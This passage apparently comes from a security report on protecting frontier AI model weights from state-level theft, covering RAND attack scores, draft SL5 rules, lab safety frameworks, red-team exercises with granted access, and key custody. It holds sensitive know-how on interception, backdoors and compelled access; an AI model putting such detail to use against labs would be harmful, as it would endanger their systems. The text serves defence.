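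The experts then helped score how likely each attack was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The scores below, from the same RAND report, are for the attacks closest to state-only avenues.

| RAND's name for the attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
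| Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Intentional back doors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Access to secret material undermining a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic, SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps are needed. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so a low score can mean that an attack is unattractive rather than infeasible.

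These numbers are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. Six of the 32 experts were government specialists, so the score for an unusual attack may rest on very few people's experience.

### What the categories mix together

RAND's wiretap category includes tapping the internet backbone, planting a microphone and sending somebody to listen to a conversation. A criminal gang could use either of its two examples, a flaw in Zoom and the laser microphone. The Soviet Union was using the laser microphone by 1947 to listen from up to 1,600 feet away, and anyone can now build a simple one for a few dollars. The score of 2 for OC3 therefore doesn't mean that gangs have a 20% to 40% chance of tapping a backbone cable.

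The scores of 4 and 5 for states need similar care, because RAND's benchmark doesn't require companies to encrypt network traffic by default until SL2, so an average SL1 company may send a lot of unencrypted data. A lab with well-encrypted links should be harder to wiretap, but the table doesn't show how much harder.

Secret codebreaking belongs under encryption vulnerabilities, where RAND cites differential cryptanalysis, Flame and Logjam. The category also includes the broken encryption of early Wi-Fi and the forged Microsoft login tokens in the SolarWinds attack. RAND expected that only a few capable states could break the most basic encryption schemes. This looks out of date now that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

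A score per operation also suits codebreaking poorly, because the main uncertainty is whether a working method exists. A method that breaks a lab's key exchange works against every connection the state has recorded, and repeated attempts won't help if the method doesn't work. RAND estimates that a state with a working method could easily use it 10,000 times a year, limited mainly by the risk of discovery.

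Intentional back doors score lowest. RAND defines them as flaws deliberately put into a security algorithm or protocol, and thinks only a few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies have enough influence to do this to popular infrastructure. Its examples include Dual EC, Crypto AG, GEA-1 and TETRA. It also mentions the suspicion that the NSA rigged the NIST curves, but the later discovery of where the curves' seeds came from made this much less plausible. Even the score of 2 implies that a state operation has at least a one in five chance of using a back door against an average company. That is high for something with so few documented cases, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the percentages.

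"Secret material" means a key or other secret that undermines a whole protocol or platform, even if it belongs to someone other than the victim. The clearest example is a certificate authority's private key, and RAND cites the DigiNotar break-in. RAND thinks this attack is probably available only to very well-resourced attackers. But it also cites the DVD copy-protection key, which anyone could use after it became public by accident.

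RAND says that eight of its 38 attacks are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, though nine rows of its table fit that description. The extra one may be military takeover, which scores 1 even for OC4 and only 2 for OC5. The nine include intentional back doors and organisational leverage, but also armed break-ins and planting a spy among job applicants. They exclude wiretaps, codebreaking and stolen protocol secrets because less capable attackers can manage some version of them. A lab that used this list to identify the attacks only states can carry out would overlook bulk interception.

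### Where legal orders fit

RAND has no separate category for compelled assistance. The closest is organisationally approved access, in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate with the attacker. RAND explains that somebody may pay the organisation for access, often covertly. Its only example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with a court's permission. But a company that obeys a court order isn't selling access, and its leaders may have fought the order first.

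Other parts of compelled assistance appear in several places on the list. Organisational leverage covers attackers who gain financial or legal power over a company, for example by investing in it. On supply chains, RAND mentions that governments may require suppliers by law to weaken their products, or may have secret agreements with them. It cites China's rule on reporting software flaws as a source of many unpublished flaws. It also warns about "break glass" access, which is emergency access to sensitive data or encryption keys that bypasses the usual controls. Experts told RAND that lawyers, engineers or law enforcement may have such access even in well-defended systems.

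Because the pieces are scattered, a security team working through the 38 attacks would assign them to different people, such as the supply chain manager and whoever handles keys. The team might not ask what a single government could obtain by ordering the carrier, the cloud host and the software maker to help at the same time.

RAND's strongest defence against such orders appears only at SL5, which calls for an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out any alternative way to retrieve keys. If no spare key exists, neither an official nor an intruder can get one from a supplier. But a lab that loses its key also loses whatever the key protected. Confidential computing, which could stop a cloud host from reading weights in memory, first appears at SL4.

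### RAND's two caveats

The experts agreed much more about attackers from OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary digital attacks than about wiretaps, supply chains and human spies. They disagreed even more about defence. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An SL4 or SL5 benchmark is therefore a compromise between people who disagreed about whether it was necessary or could work.

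Labs face a harder task than RAND's analysis implies if their own country's intelligence services operate at home. RAND doesn't adjust any scores for this, so an American lab and a Chinese lab would use the same scores even though different governments can give them orders.

### Interception of research ideas

Interception matters more for ideas than for weights, because one overheard call may be enough to steal an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attacks. Six are new, including long-range surveillance from outside a building and drawing secrets out of researchers in friendly conversation. Their list also keeps eavesdropping and wiretaps, and explicitly includes the internet backbone.

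The list omits intentional back doors and access that the organisation has approved. It covers some of this ground elsewhere, since Crypto AG's rigged machines appear under equipment that a lab buys. But a lab that planned its defences from this list alone would not be prompted to ask who chose the constants in its encryption, or which employees would know about a court order.

Their report adds post-quantum encryption only at level 4, which now looks too late. A lab could meet level 2 or 3 with an ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange and leave all its recorded discussions open to later decryption, even though a hybrid exchange would add little burden.

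At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for different research compartments to use different suppliers. A state that has tampered with one supplier's equipment would then reach only part of the lab's research. This is one of the few measures in either RAND report that would limit the damage from a back door nobody has found.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, version 0.1 from March 2026, focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a lab close to automating AI research, whose models rival states would have strong reasons to steal. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed, though the task force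 doesn't claim that every contributor endorses the whole draft.

Under the draft, the lab keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The network may cover several sites, but the machines that handle the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. A tap on a long-distance cable therefore shouldn't capture a full set of weights.

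Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how fast data can leave. At an illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days to get out, compared with 40 seconds over the 400-gigabit link described earlier. The limit slows the theft even if the lab never notices it. But a one-page description of a training method, at about 4 kilobytes, would get out in a thirtieth of a second. The task force has not yet set the actual limit, which has to be high enough for the models' legitimate output.

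Anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible, and suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites once a day. Using disks keeps the data off cables that an attacker could reach, but a state can stop a courier at a border or an airport, so the data's safety depends on who holds the key.

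The remaining traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. An attacker who knows a flaw in one company's device still has to get past the other, although both may depend on the same weakened algorithm. Traffic that leaves an enclave's secure area must also run through protected cabling, even if it is encrypted. American government rules for classified facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, so the draft is stricter here than the rules it borrows from.

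Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether two devices can secure a long-distance link against a state, and which kind of device is good enough. The draft requires validation to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, an American government standard for commercial encryption products. The NSA certifies a higher grade, Type 1, but only for the government and its contractors, so a lab could probably obtain it only with official help.

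The choice depends partly on which state the lab is worried about. The NSA may know about attacks that commercial laboratories don't, so its approval would be useful evidence that a product can resist a Russian or Chinese operation. A lab outside the United States would also need to consider that the NSA once promoted Dual EC. Commercial validation has failed too, as with Juniper's software.

The draft's threat model lists spies on the staff, tampered supplies, physical intrusion, network attacks, side channels and malicious inputs to AI models, but not legal orders. The rules for reviewing suppliers do include foreign ownership, control or influence as a factor to consider, which would flag a supplier that a foreign government could command. They are less useful for a domestic supplier that the lab's own government could command.

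Under the draft, a lab's own security chief certifies that its buildings meet the rules. The task force is also unsure how much assurance this gives compared with government approval, so a customer who hears that a lab meets this standard should ask who certified the buildings.

### What AI companies promise

AI companies' safety frameworks link a model's dangerous abilities to the security it needs. These frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Companies revise their frameworks often, so a promise to defend against certain attackers holds only for the version that contains it.

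In the policy it was using in May 2025, Anthropic said that models at its third safety level, ASL-3, should be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal the weights. The detailed list of attackers covered activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and states that target the company with novel attacks.

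Bulk interception is hard to place in this division. A system like Tempora is broad and untargeted when it copies a cable's traffic, so read literally, ASL-3 security should withstand it. The same operation becomes targeted when an analyst searches the stored traffic for Anthropic's name, and novel when a codebreaker applies a secret method to it. Anthropic could reasonably have claimed that encrypting its traffic let it resist the copying, without claiming to resist what a state might do with the copy.

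Anthropic replaced this structure in February 2026. The first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is instead built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside review. The old safety levels now appear in an appendix. Anyone who quotes "ASL-3" as evidence about attackers therefore needs to give the date, and should check the latest risk report for what the company says now.

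The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's security levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The SL4 recommendation accounts for interception and legal cover, because SL4 is meant to stop OC4 attackers and RAND's definition of OC4 includes both. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed practices such as threat modelling, layered defences and independent audits without tying them to a class of attacker, so readers can check whether OpenAI follows them but can't tell which states it expects them to stop.

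The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final text lets each company decide whether it expects attacks by states, so two signatories can comply with very different goals.

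The Code also asks companies to encrypt unreleased weights with at least 256-bit security. Companies will probably take this to mean AES with a 256-bit key. A strict reading would also rule out protecting that key with P-256 or Curve25519, which offer only about 128 bits of security even against published attacks.

These 2025 descriptions sort attackers by identity and level of effort, and none mentions interception, legal orders or codebreaking by name. Readers therefore have to work out which avenues each attacker could use.

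### What "meets SL3" means

A lab that says it meets SL3 could mean that it has adopted the measures on RAND's list, or that it could probably defeat an OC3 attacker. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so adopting the measures doesn't prove that the lab could probably defeat such an attacker. A good red team can test that fairly directly, because an OC3 attacker is roughly ten experienced professionals with a million dollars.

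Neither claim reveals much about state-only avenues. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. SL3 therefore covers wiretaps, but only the kinds that a criminal gang or an employee could carry out. Defences against intentional back doors start at SL4. An SL3 lab should already meet SL2's requirements to encrypt its traffic and keep its keys in a key-management system, which make a simple cable tap much less useful. But the lab's cloud host could run that system, and the key exchange could use an elliptic curve that a state knows how to break.

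A claim to meet SL4 or SL5 at least accounts for attackers with access to cables and legal cover, but it is much harder to verify. In 2024, RAND thought that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that none was likely to without help from the national security community. Even if a lab did reach SL5, that wouldn't show whether it had considered the possibility of an order from its own government.

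## Testing by giving the tester what a state would have

To test its defenses against state attackers, a lab can give its testers what a state could obtain by means the testers aren't allowed to use. For example, nobody may tap a backbone cable for a test, but the lab can copy its own traffic at the edge of its network and give the testers the copy. They then try to reach the weights from the position a state would have after a successful tap. The exercise shows how much damage a tap would do, but not how hard the tap would be. Banks, armed forces and security companies already use versions of this method.

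### Leg-ups in European bank tests

The European Central Bank maintains TIBER-EU, a shared method for attacking banks with their consent. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, and the bank's defenders, the blue team, don't know that a test is under way. A small control team inside the bank runs the test with test managers from a public authority. EU law now requires similar tests of the most important banks, exchanges, clearing houses and insurers, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for them.

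If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, which the regulation defines as assistance or information that lets testers continue an attack they cannot advance on their own, when no reasonable alternative exists. It might be an account, a device on the internal network or a description of a system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that real attackers may have months to prepare and ignore the moral, ethical and legal boundaries that testers respect. The ECB was thinking mainly of knowledge of a bank's internal systems, but the point about legal boundaries applies even more strongly to attack avenues that only states have.

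Several rules keep the help from spoiling the test. The bank should hand over only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no ethical limits. It should not hand over the flags, which are the targets agreed in advance, or switch off security controls. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) tells testers to list, before the attack begins, the leg-ups they may need and to state what each consists of, who grants it, and the deadline and procedure for granting it.

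The testers' final report and the summary that goes to the authority must both list every leg-up. The bank also receives an attestation that the test took place. The regulation requires the attestation to give the dates and the functions tested, but not the leg-ups, so someone who sees only the attestation can't tell whether the testers broke in or started with an account from the bank. If a lab publishes the result of such a test, it should list the leg-ups alongside the result.

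A lab would have to adapt these rules slightly. Banks use leg-ups mostly as a fallback, but a lab has to plan them from the start because its testers can't attempt the step that only a state could take. The ban on switching off controls is worth keeping. For example, to test what a state could do after breaking the lab's link encryption, the lab can copy traffic just before the device encrypts it and give the copy to the testers. Turning the encryption off would give them the same data but would also expose the traffic to real attackers.

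A TIBER-EU test includes at least three scenarios, and one of them, called scenario-X, may use techniques that nobody has seen yet but that the testers expect in the future. An unpublished attack on a common encryption method would suit scenario-X well.

### White cards and assumed breach

In a military exercise, neutral controllers run the scenario. If the rules forbid the attacking team from doing something for real, the controllers can issue a white card, a notice that the players must act as if it had happened. For example, the controllers might tell the attackers that they now have a login to the supply system, or tell the defenders that their main link to headquarters is down.

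The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, uses a similar procedure. According to its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* account of fiscal year 2023, specialists work out how a successful intrusion would affect a mission, and the controllers add that effect to the scenario. The office also designed a wargame to let commanders practise under conditions that exercises generally don't permit.

DOT&E makes granted access more credible by having other teams gain it first against live defences. A red team in an exercise of one or two weeks has little time for stealth, so these other teams work inside military networks for much longer and hand over the access they gain. One such operation in 2023 lasted about six months and involved three teams. An AI lab could do the same for the ordinary parts of an attack, such as getting into an employee's account, and grant access outright only for the steps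 that no tester is allowed to attempt.

Commercial testers offer assumed-breach tests, in which the client gives them an ordinary employee's laptop or account and the test begins there. The assumption is that some attacker will eventually get that far. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found this realistic for military networks after years of its own assessments. In 2023, most of the commands it assessed had effective outer defences, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded, which a test of the outer defences alone would not have shown.

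### How far red teams fall short of states

The Pentagon's red teams fall well short of imitating a state, although they should be better placed to do so than a lab's contractors because they work for a government and attack networks it owns. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), calls for more trained testers and finds that the teams need more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio links and AI to help the military defend against advanced states.

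The test office shrank after an order from the defence secretary in May 2025. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2026 that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

According to the 2023 account, assessment teams can't fully imitate the most advanced adversaries because intelligence about what those adversaries can do is so highly classified. More money would not solve this problem. The red teams had also lost many of their most experienced members, and private companies offered better salaries. About a year earlier, the office had said that its red teams lacked the people and resources to routinely imitate sophisticated near-peer attackers (Breaking Defense, 2022). In its report for 2018, DOT&E complained that realistic exercises against advanced attackers had still not become routine, although the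 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered them in 2011.

GAO's 2018 review of weapons systems shows that testers found serious problems despite the shortfall, because fairly simple tools were enough to take control of systems still in development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and gained full control in a day. GAO warned that the tests had been limited in scope and sophistication, so the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

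If a red team with modest resources breaks in, the client knows that a state could too, but the client learns much less if the team fails, because a state might have succeeded. Testers are increasingly likely to fail against frontier labs with good defences, so these labs have the most to gain from giving testers what a state would have.

### What the lab can hand over

The table gives a possible grant for each of the main state-only avenues. The lab can prepare each grant from things it owns or controls.

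| Avenue | What the tester gets | What the lab then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | A full recording of a week's encrypted traffic between two sites | What packet sizes and timing reveal; whether any of the traffic is unencrypted |
| Secret codebreaking | The plaintext of one encrypted link | Whether a second layer still protects the weights; which passwords and keys cross the link |
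| Harvest now, decrypt later | A month of research messages from a year ago | How many of the ideas and login details are still worth stealing |
| False certificate | A valid certificate for the lab's domain and a position in front of a test server | How soon staff spot the certificate in public logs; which programs refuse the connection |
| Order to a phone carrier | A month of one research team's call records | Whether the tester can tell who is working on what, and with whom outside the lab |
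| Order to a cloud host | An administrator's session in the lab's cloud account | Whether the tester can decrypt a dummy model; whether an alert reaches a log the host can't edit |
| Weakened standard | A VPN device whose random numbers the tester can predict | How much traffic the tester can decrypt; how long replacing the device takes |
| Order to a software supplier | A harmless program that staff install as if it were the supplier's update | Whether the program can send data out; who notices |
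| Equipment diverted in transit | A new server with a harmless change to its firmware | Whether checks on delivery find the change before the server receives any weights |

To get the certificate, the control team can ask a certificate authority that the lab doesn't normally use, without telling the security staff. The lab owns the domain, so the request is legitimate and the certificate is genuine. For call records, the lab needs the consent of the employees concerned, and it should use test accounts instead of customers' conversations wherever it can.

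Researchers have already published experiments that work this way. McDonald and Bar Or recorded their own encrypted chatbot traffic, and Checkoway and colleagues installed their own version of Dual EC's back door. These experiments measured what the attacker would gain, but testing whether a lab's security staff would notice the attack and how they would respond requires an exercise inside the lab.

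### A worked exercise

A hypothetical lab has two data centres joined by a 400-gigabit link, with an encryption device at each end that protects everything crossing it. Before sending a model, the lab's transfer program also encrypts the file with a new AES key, so the weights have two layers of encryption. The program encrypts the AES key with the receiving site's P-256 elliptic-curve public key and sends it with the file. The lab wants to know what would happen if a state could decrypt the outer layer.

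The control team first writes down its assumption that the devices' random numbers are predictable, so the attacker can read everything inside the outer layer but can't change it. The team then creates a dummy model, a 2-terabyte file in the usual format filled with meaningless numbers. The lab's systems transfer and back up the dummy as if it were real, and no real model crosses the link that week. For five days, the control team copies all traffic just before it enters the encryption device. The copy goes to a storage machine in a locked room, where the testers work.

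**Can the testers recover the weights?** They find the dummy's main transfer but can't read it, because the inner layer of encryption still protects it. On the third day they notice another 2-terabyte transfer that repeats every six hours. An old backup program is copying the latest version of the model to the other site without adding the inner layer. Each copy takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The testers reassemble one and confirm that its fingerprint matches the dummy's. The lab's design documents had correctly stated that model transfers have two layers of encryption, but nobody had counted backups as transfers.

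The lab repairs the backup program, and the control team repeats the exercise with a different cause. This time, the state can read the outer layer because it can break 256-bit elliptic curves, which would also let it recover the AES key for the inner layer. The testers can't break the curve themselves, so the control team gives them the AES key, and they open the main transfer as well. The inner layer protected the weights when the cause was predictable random numbers in the outer device, but a broken curve defeats both layers. The grant has to specify a cause because the cause determines what else the attacker can read.

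No alarm goes off while the control team copies the traffic, and a real cable tap would not set one off either. The security staff can first detect the attack when the attacker uses something from the recording. The testers find a login token for the server that schedules training jobs and, with the control team's approval, use it to log in. An alarm sounds after 20 minutes, but an analyst blames a faulty script. Staff start a proper investigation only after a second login, 26 hours after the first.

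**How long does the lab take to change its keys?** The control team gives the security staff a white card saying that an attacker can read the outer layer. The lab's plan allows four hours for changing the keys, but the staff take 31 hours. Only two people may load keys into the devices, and one is on holiday. If the backups had continued in their old form, at least five more complete copies of the model would have crossed the link during those 31 hours.

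The new keys would not have helped against the first cause, because an attacker who can predict the devices' random numbers can work out the new keys too. Stopping the transfers works against both causes. The staff do this after two hours, when somebody asks whether the backups can wait. Replacing the devices takes several weeks.

The lab can now report that a state able to read the outer layer would have obtained a complete model within about six and a half hours of starting to listen, and that the lab could not have noticed until the state used something it had copied. The lab has repaired the backups, but it still has to protect the AES keys with a hybrid exchange or have staff carry keys between the sites. It also needs a third person who can load keys and a rule that transfers stop first.

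### How much to grant

The testers in this exercise had every packet for five days. A state might miss some packets, or it might have to spend millions of dollars on each key it breaks and so be able to read only a few connections. Giving testers more than a state would have can therefore lead the lab to spend money on a problem that no attacker could exploit.

A grant can also give the tester too little, which is more dangerous because it makes the lab look safer than it is. For example, a tester with an administrator's session in the lab's own cloud account still can't read a rented machine's memory from outside the machine, which the cloud host could do. If the tester fails to get the weights, the lab still doesn't know whether the host could get them.

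mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide from a security company, advises giving the smallest possible leg-up and documenting it rigorously. This makes sense in a bank test, where the help only has to get the testers past an obstacle. When the grant replaces a state operation, it should match what the operation would produce, which may be a great deal. The ECB's criterion, what an advanced attacker could have obtained, fits better. Documented operations can help with the size. Tempora kept the content of communications for three days, for example, while the German government's draft law would have let the BND store it for up to six months.

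A lab can avoid some of this argument by starting with a small grant and increasing it. In the worked exercise, the plaintext of a single backup connection would have been enough to recover the model, so it doesn't matter whether five days of traffic was too generous. If the testers fail with one connection but succeed with a hundred, the lab can ask people with intelligence experience whether a state would have the resources to break a hundred keys.

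### Unknown avenues and unknown odds

A lab cannot grant testers an attack avenue that nobody has thought of, but it can reduce this problem by granting them the result of an attack instead of the method. A broken curve, predictable random numbers, a stolen key and a secret order to the device's maker could all let a state read the same link. Testers hired in 2025 could not have known about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI would announce in December 2026, but they could still have asked for the plaintext of a link and found the unprotected backups.

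This doesn't help when the lab doesn't foresee the attack. Before 2024, a lab might have considered a recording of encrypted chatbot traffic harmless and seen no reason to give one to a tester. Weiss and colleagues then reconstructed answers from the lengths of the encrypted tokens. Scenario-X gives testers time to look for such unforeseen attacks, but they may not find any.

A more basic objection is that the exercise provides evidence about the probability that the lab loses its model if a state uses the avenue against it (c), but not about the probability that a state has the avenue and uses it against the lab (p). Even so, the risk from the avenue is p × c, so if repairing the backups reduces c from 90% to 10%, the risk falls to a ninth of what it was, whatever the value of p.

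The same reasoning can help a lab choose between repairs. Suppose moving some keys out of the cloud would reduce the probability of losing the model after an order to the cloud host from 60% to 20%. If q is the probability of such an order, this repair removes 0.4q of risk, while repairing the backups removes 0.8p. If both cost the same, the lab should repair the backups first unless it thinks the order is more than twice as likely as the attack on the link. This comparison is easier to judge than either probability on its own. But if both probabilities are tiny, both repairs may cost more than they are worth, and this kind of exercise can't determine whether they do. The values of c are also rough, since one exercise shows only whether one team succeeded once.

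### When the owner refuses

Grants avoid most of the consent problem because the lab gives the tester only what belongs to the lab. They can't be used to test the host's own defences, for example whether its staff would notice a colleague using emergency access to enter the lab's account. That requires a test inside the host, which the host can refuse.

The Pentagon has had this problem despite being a very large customer. In 2023, DOT&E wrote that limited access to proprietary cloud infrastructure had prevented the Defense Department from independently assessing commercial clouds, including some that held classified data. The department's main cloud contracts and recent legislation both required such tests. The following year, DOT&E still described testing in commercial clouds as a challenge, but it completed an assessment of Oracle's cloud infrastructure in June 2024, so owners don't always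 refuse. A lab has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can make signing conditional on the right to test.

European banks have two arrangements that labs could copy. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) allows an outside provider's staff to join the control team, and recommends an early, confidential conversation with the provider's senior management. Somebody at the provider then knows about the test and can intervene before colleagues shut down important servers or call the police. The EU rules also allow pooled tests of several financial institutions that use the same provider. At least one scenario must cover the provider's underlying systems. Several labs that rent from one cloud host could propose a joint test, which would take less of the host's time than a separate test for each lab.

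If the host still refuses, the lab should list the host's ability to detect misuse as untested and assume in its own exercises that the host would notice nothing. The testers then get an administrator's session with no risk that the host will discover them, and the lab learns whether its own keys, logs and alarms are enough.

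## Judging security from design, key custody and jurisdiction

A lab can give its testers a copy of its traffic, but not its cloud host's control over a rented machine's memory. An assessor can still judge whether the weights would be safe from an attacker with that control, and doesn't need any outsider to consent to a test attack. The assessor reads the design, finds out who holds the encryption keys and works out which governments could give orders to which suppliers.

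### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is secure, which states its evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them. Engineers write similar arguments for railways, oil platforms and nuclear plants, because nobody can test their safety by causing a disaster. For an attack avenue available only to states, the assessor assumes that the hardest step has already succeeded and asks what still keeps the attacker from getting the weights.

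Suppose a lab trains a 2-terabyte model in its home country and runs copies of it on its own servers in a rented building abroad. It wants to argue that the foreign government could not get a complete copy within six months by controlling the network, breaking one public-key method, or giving the landlord a secret order. Its design borrows from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Encrypted disks carry the model abroad, and hardware limits the data leaving the servers to 1 megabit per second.

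| The government can | Why the weights stay safe | Evidence to check | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and alter all network traffic | At the limit, a full copy takes about 185 days to leave | Wiring diagrams; a test of the limiter; a list of every program that sends data | The limiter covers every exit |
| Break any one public-key method | Staff carry the disks' AES key by hand; software updates need two signatures based on different mathematics | A list of every key, its origin and who has a copy | AES holds, and nobody gets both the disks and the key |
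| Order the landlord to help | The landlord has no login and no keys; the servers erase their keys if somebody opens them | A list of accounts; an attempt to open a spare server | The tamper sensors work on a running machine |

The assessor then looks for facts that would invalidate each row. A forgotten backup program, like the one in the last section's exercise, would invalidate the first row if it used a cable that bypassed the limiter. The limit also depends on how the lab uses the site. One megabit per second is about 31,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each, enough for roughly 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second. That may suit a research team, but a public chatbot would need far more. If the lab raised the limit a thousandfold, someone could copy the model out in about four and a half hours.

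The landlord's row is the weakest. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever AI chips hold unencrypted data, but point out that the makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models. With today's hardware, the lab would probably have to drop the landlord from its claim or move to a country where it doesn't expect such an order. States can also combine avenues. For example, border police who seize a disk might also search the colleague carrying its key.

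An assurance case can go badly wrong if its author sets out to prove a conclusion that everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. It left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A lab can reduce this risk by paying a second assessor to challenge the argument, and by publishing the assumptions even if the evidence must stay confidential.

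### Two layers and the causes they share

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets American agencies protect classified information with commercial products if they use two layers of encryption. Its current design for connecting sites, dated 27 March 2026, sends data across an untrusted network through two independent tunnels, one inside the other, according to the NSA's *Capability Packages*. The NSA also has a two-layer design for stored data.

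The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose each of two layers fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both at once. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.01 and each layer fails for its own reasons with probability 0.09, so both fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0181, almost twice as high. The table extends the calculation to other shares and to a third layer.

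| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A tenth | 0.0181 | 0.0107 |
| Half | 0.0525 | 0.0501 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each layer has a 0.1 chance of failing and the layers fail independently, adding a third layer to two cuts the risk that all of them fail to a tenth of what it was. If a tenth of each layer's failures are common to all layers, the third layer cuts the risk by less than half, because the 0.01 chance of a common failure remains however many layers there are. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody knows the real share of common failures for any product. The assessor can still look for common causes, such as one administrator who configures both layers, one random number chip inside both devices, or one government that can order both makers to help.

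Buying from two suppliers removes some common causes of failure, such as a programming mistake by one supplier, but not a broken algorithm that both products use. Dunker and Green's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, a briefing on the programme, explains that the inner and outer components must be diverse but that both layers can use IPsec, a common standard for encrypting network traffic. Both layers also follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the agency originally required two separate vendors but now permits some solutions from a single manufacturer.

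This makes sense for the NSA, which chose the algorithms and may worry more about faulty products. An AI lab that worries about secret codebreaking needs the layers to use different mathematics as well. For example, one layer could use ML-KEM and the other hand-carried keys, although a break of AES itself would defeat both.

### Who holds the keys

For each key, the assessor should ask who generated it, who can use it, who can restore it after a loss, and which governments could order any of those people to help. Recovery arrangements often create unexpected access, because a supplier that can restore a lost key can also restore it for the police.

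Dividing a key among several holders keeps any one of them from handing it over. Thiergart and colleagues suggest such methods for enforcing joint approval of sensitive operations. In the simplest version, any two of three holders can rebuild the key. If the key is 7, the lab picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives each holder one point on the line, at x = 1, 2 or 3, where the heights are 10, 13 and 16. Together, the first and third holders can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0, which is the key, must be 10 − 3 = 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can start at any height. Real systems do the same calculation with remainders after division by a large prime.

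If the holders of a divided key are separate organisations in three countries, no one government can order enough of them to help. Three subsidiaries of an American company would offer little protection against an American order, since the CLOUD Act covers data under the parent's control wherever it is stored. The lab also has to reassemble the key whenever it loads the model, and the machine that does this holds the whole key. If that machine belongs to a cloud host under government order, the government could get the key the next time the model is loaded.

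### Confidential computing and a host under order

Confidential computing is the main technical answer to this problem, because it keeps a machine's memory encrypted with keys that the host's hypervisor never has. Before sending the key to the weights, the lab uses a procedure called remote attestation to check what it is dealing with:

1. The host starts the lab's virtual machine, and the processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
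2. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, its own identity and its firmware version.
3. The lab's key server checks that the chip's maker vouches for the signing key and that the fingerprint is the expected one.
4. If both checks succeed, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection tied to the report.

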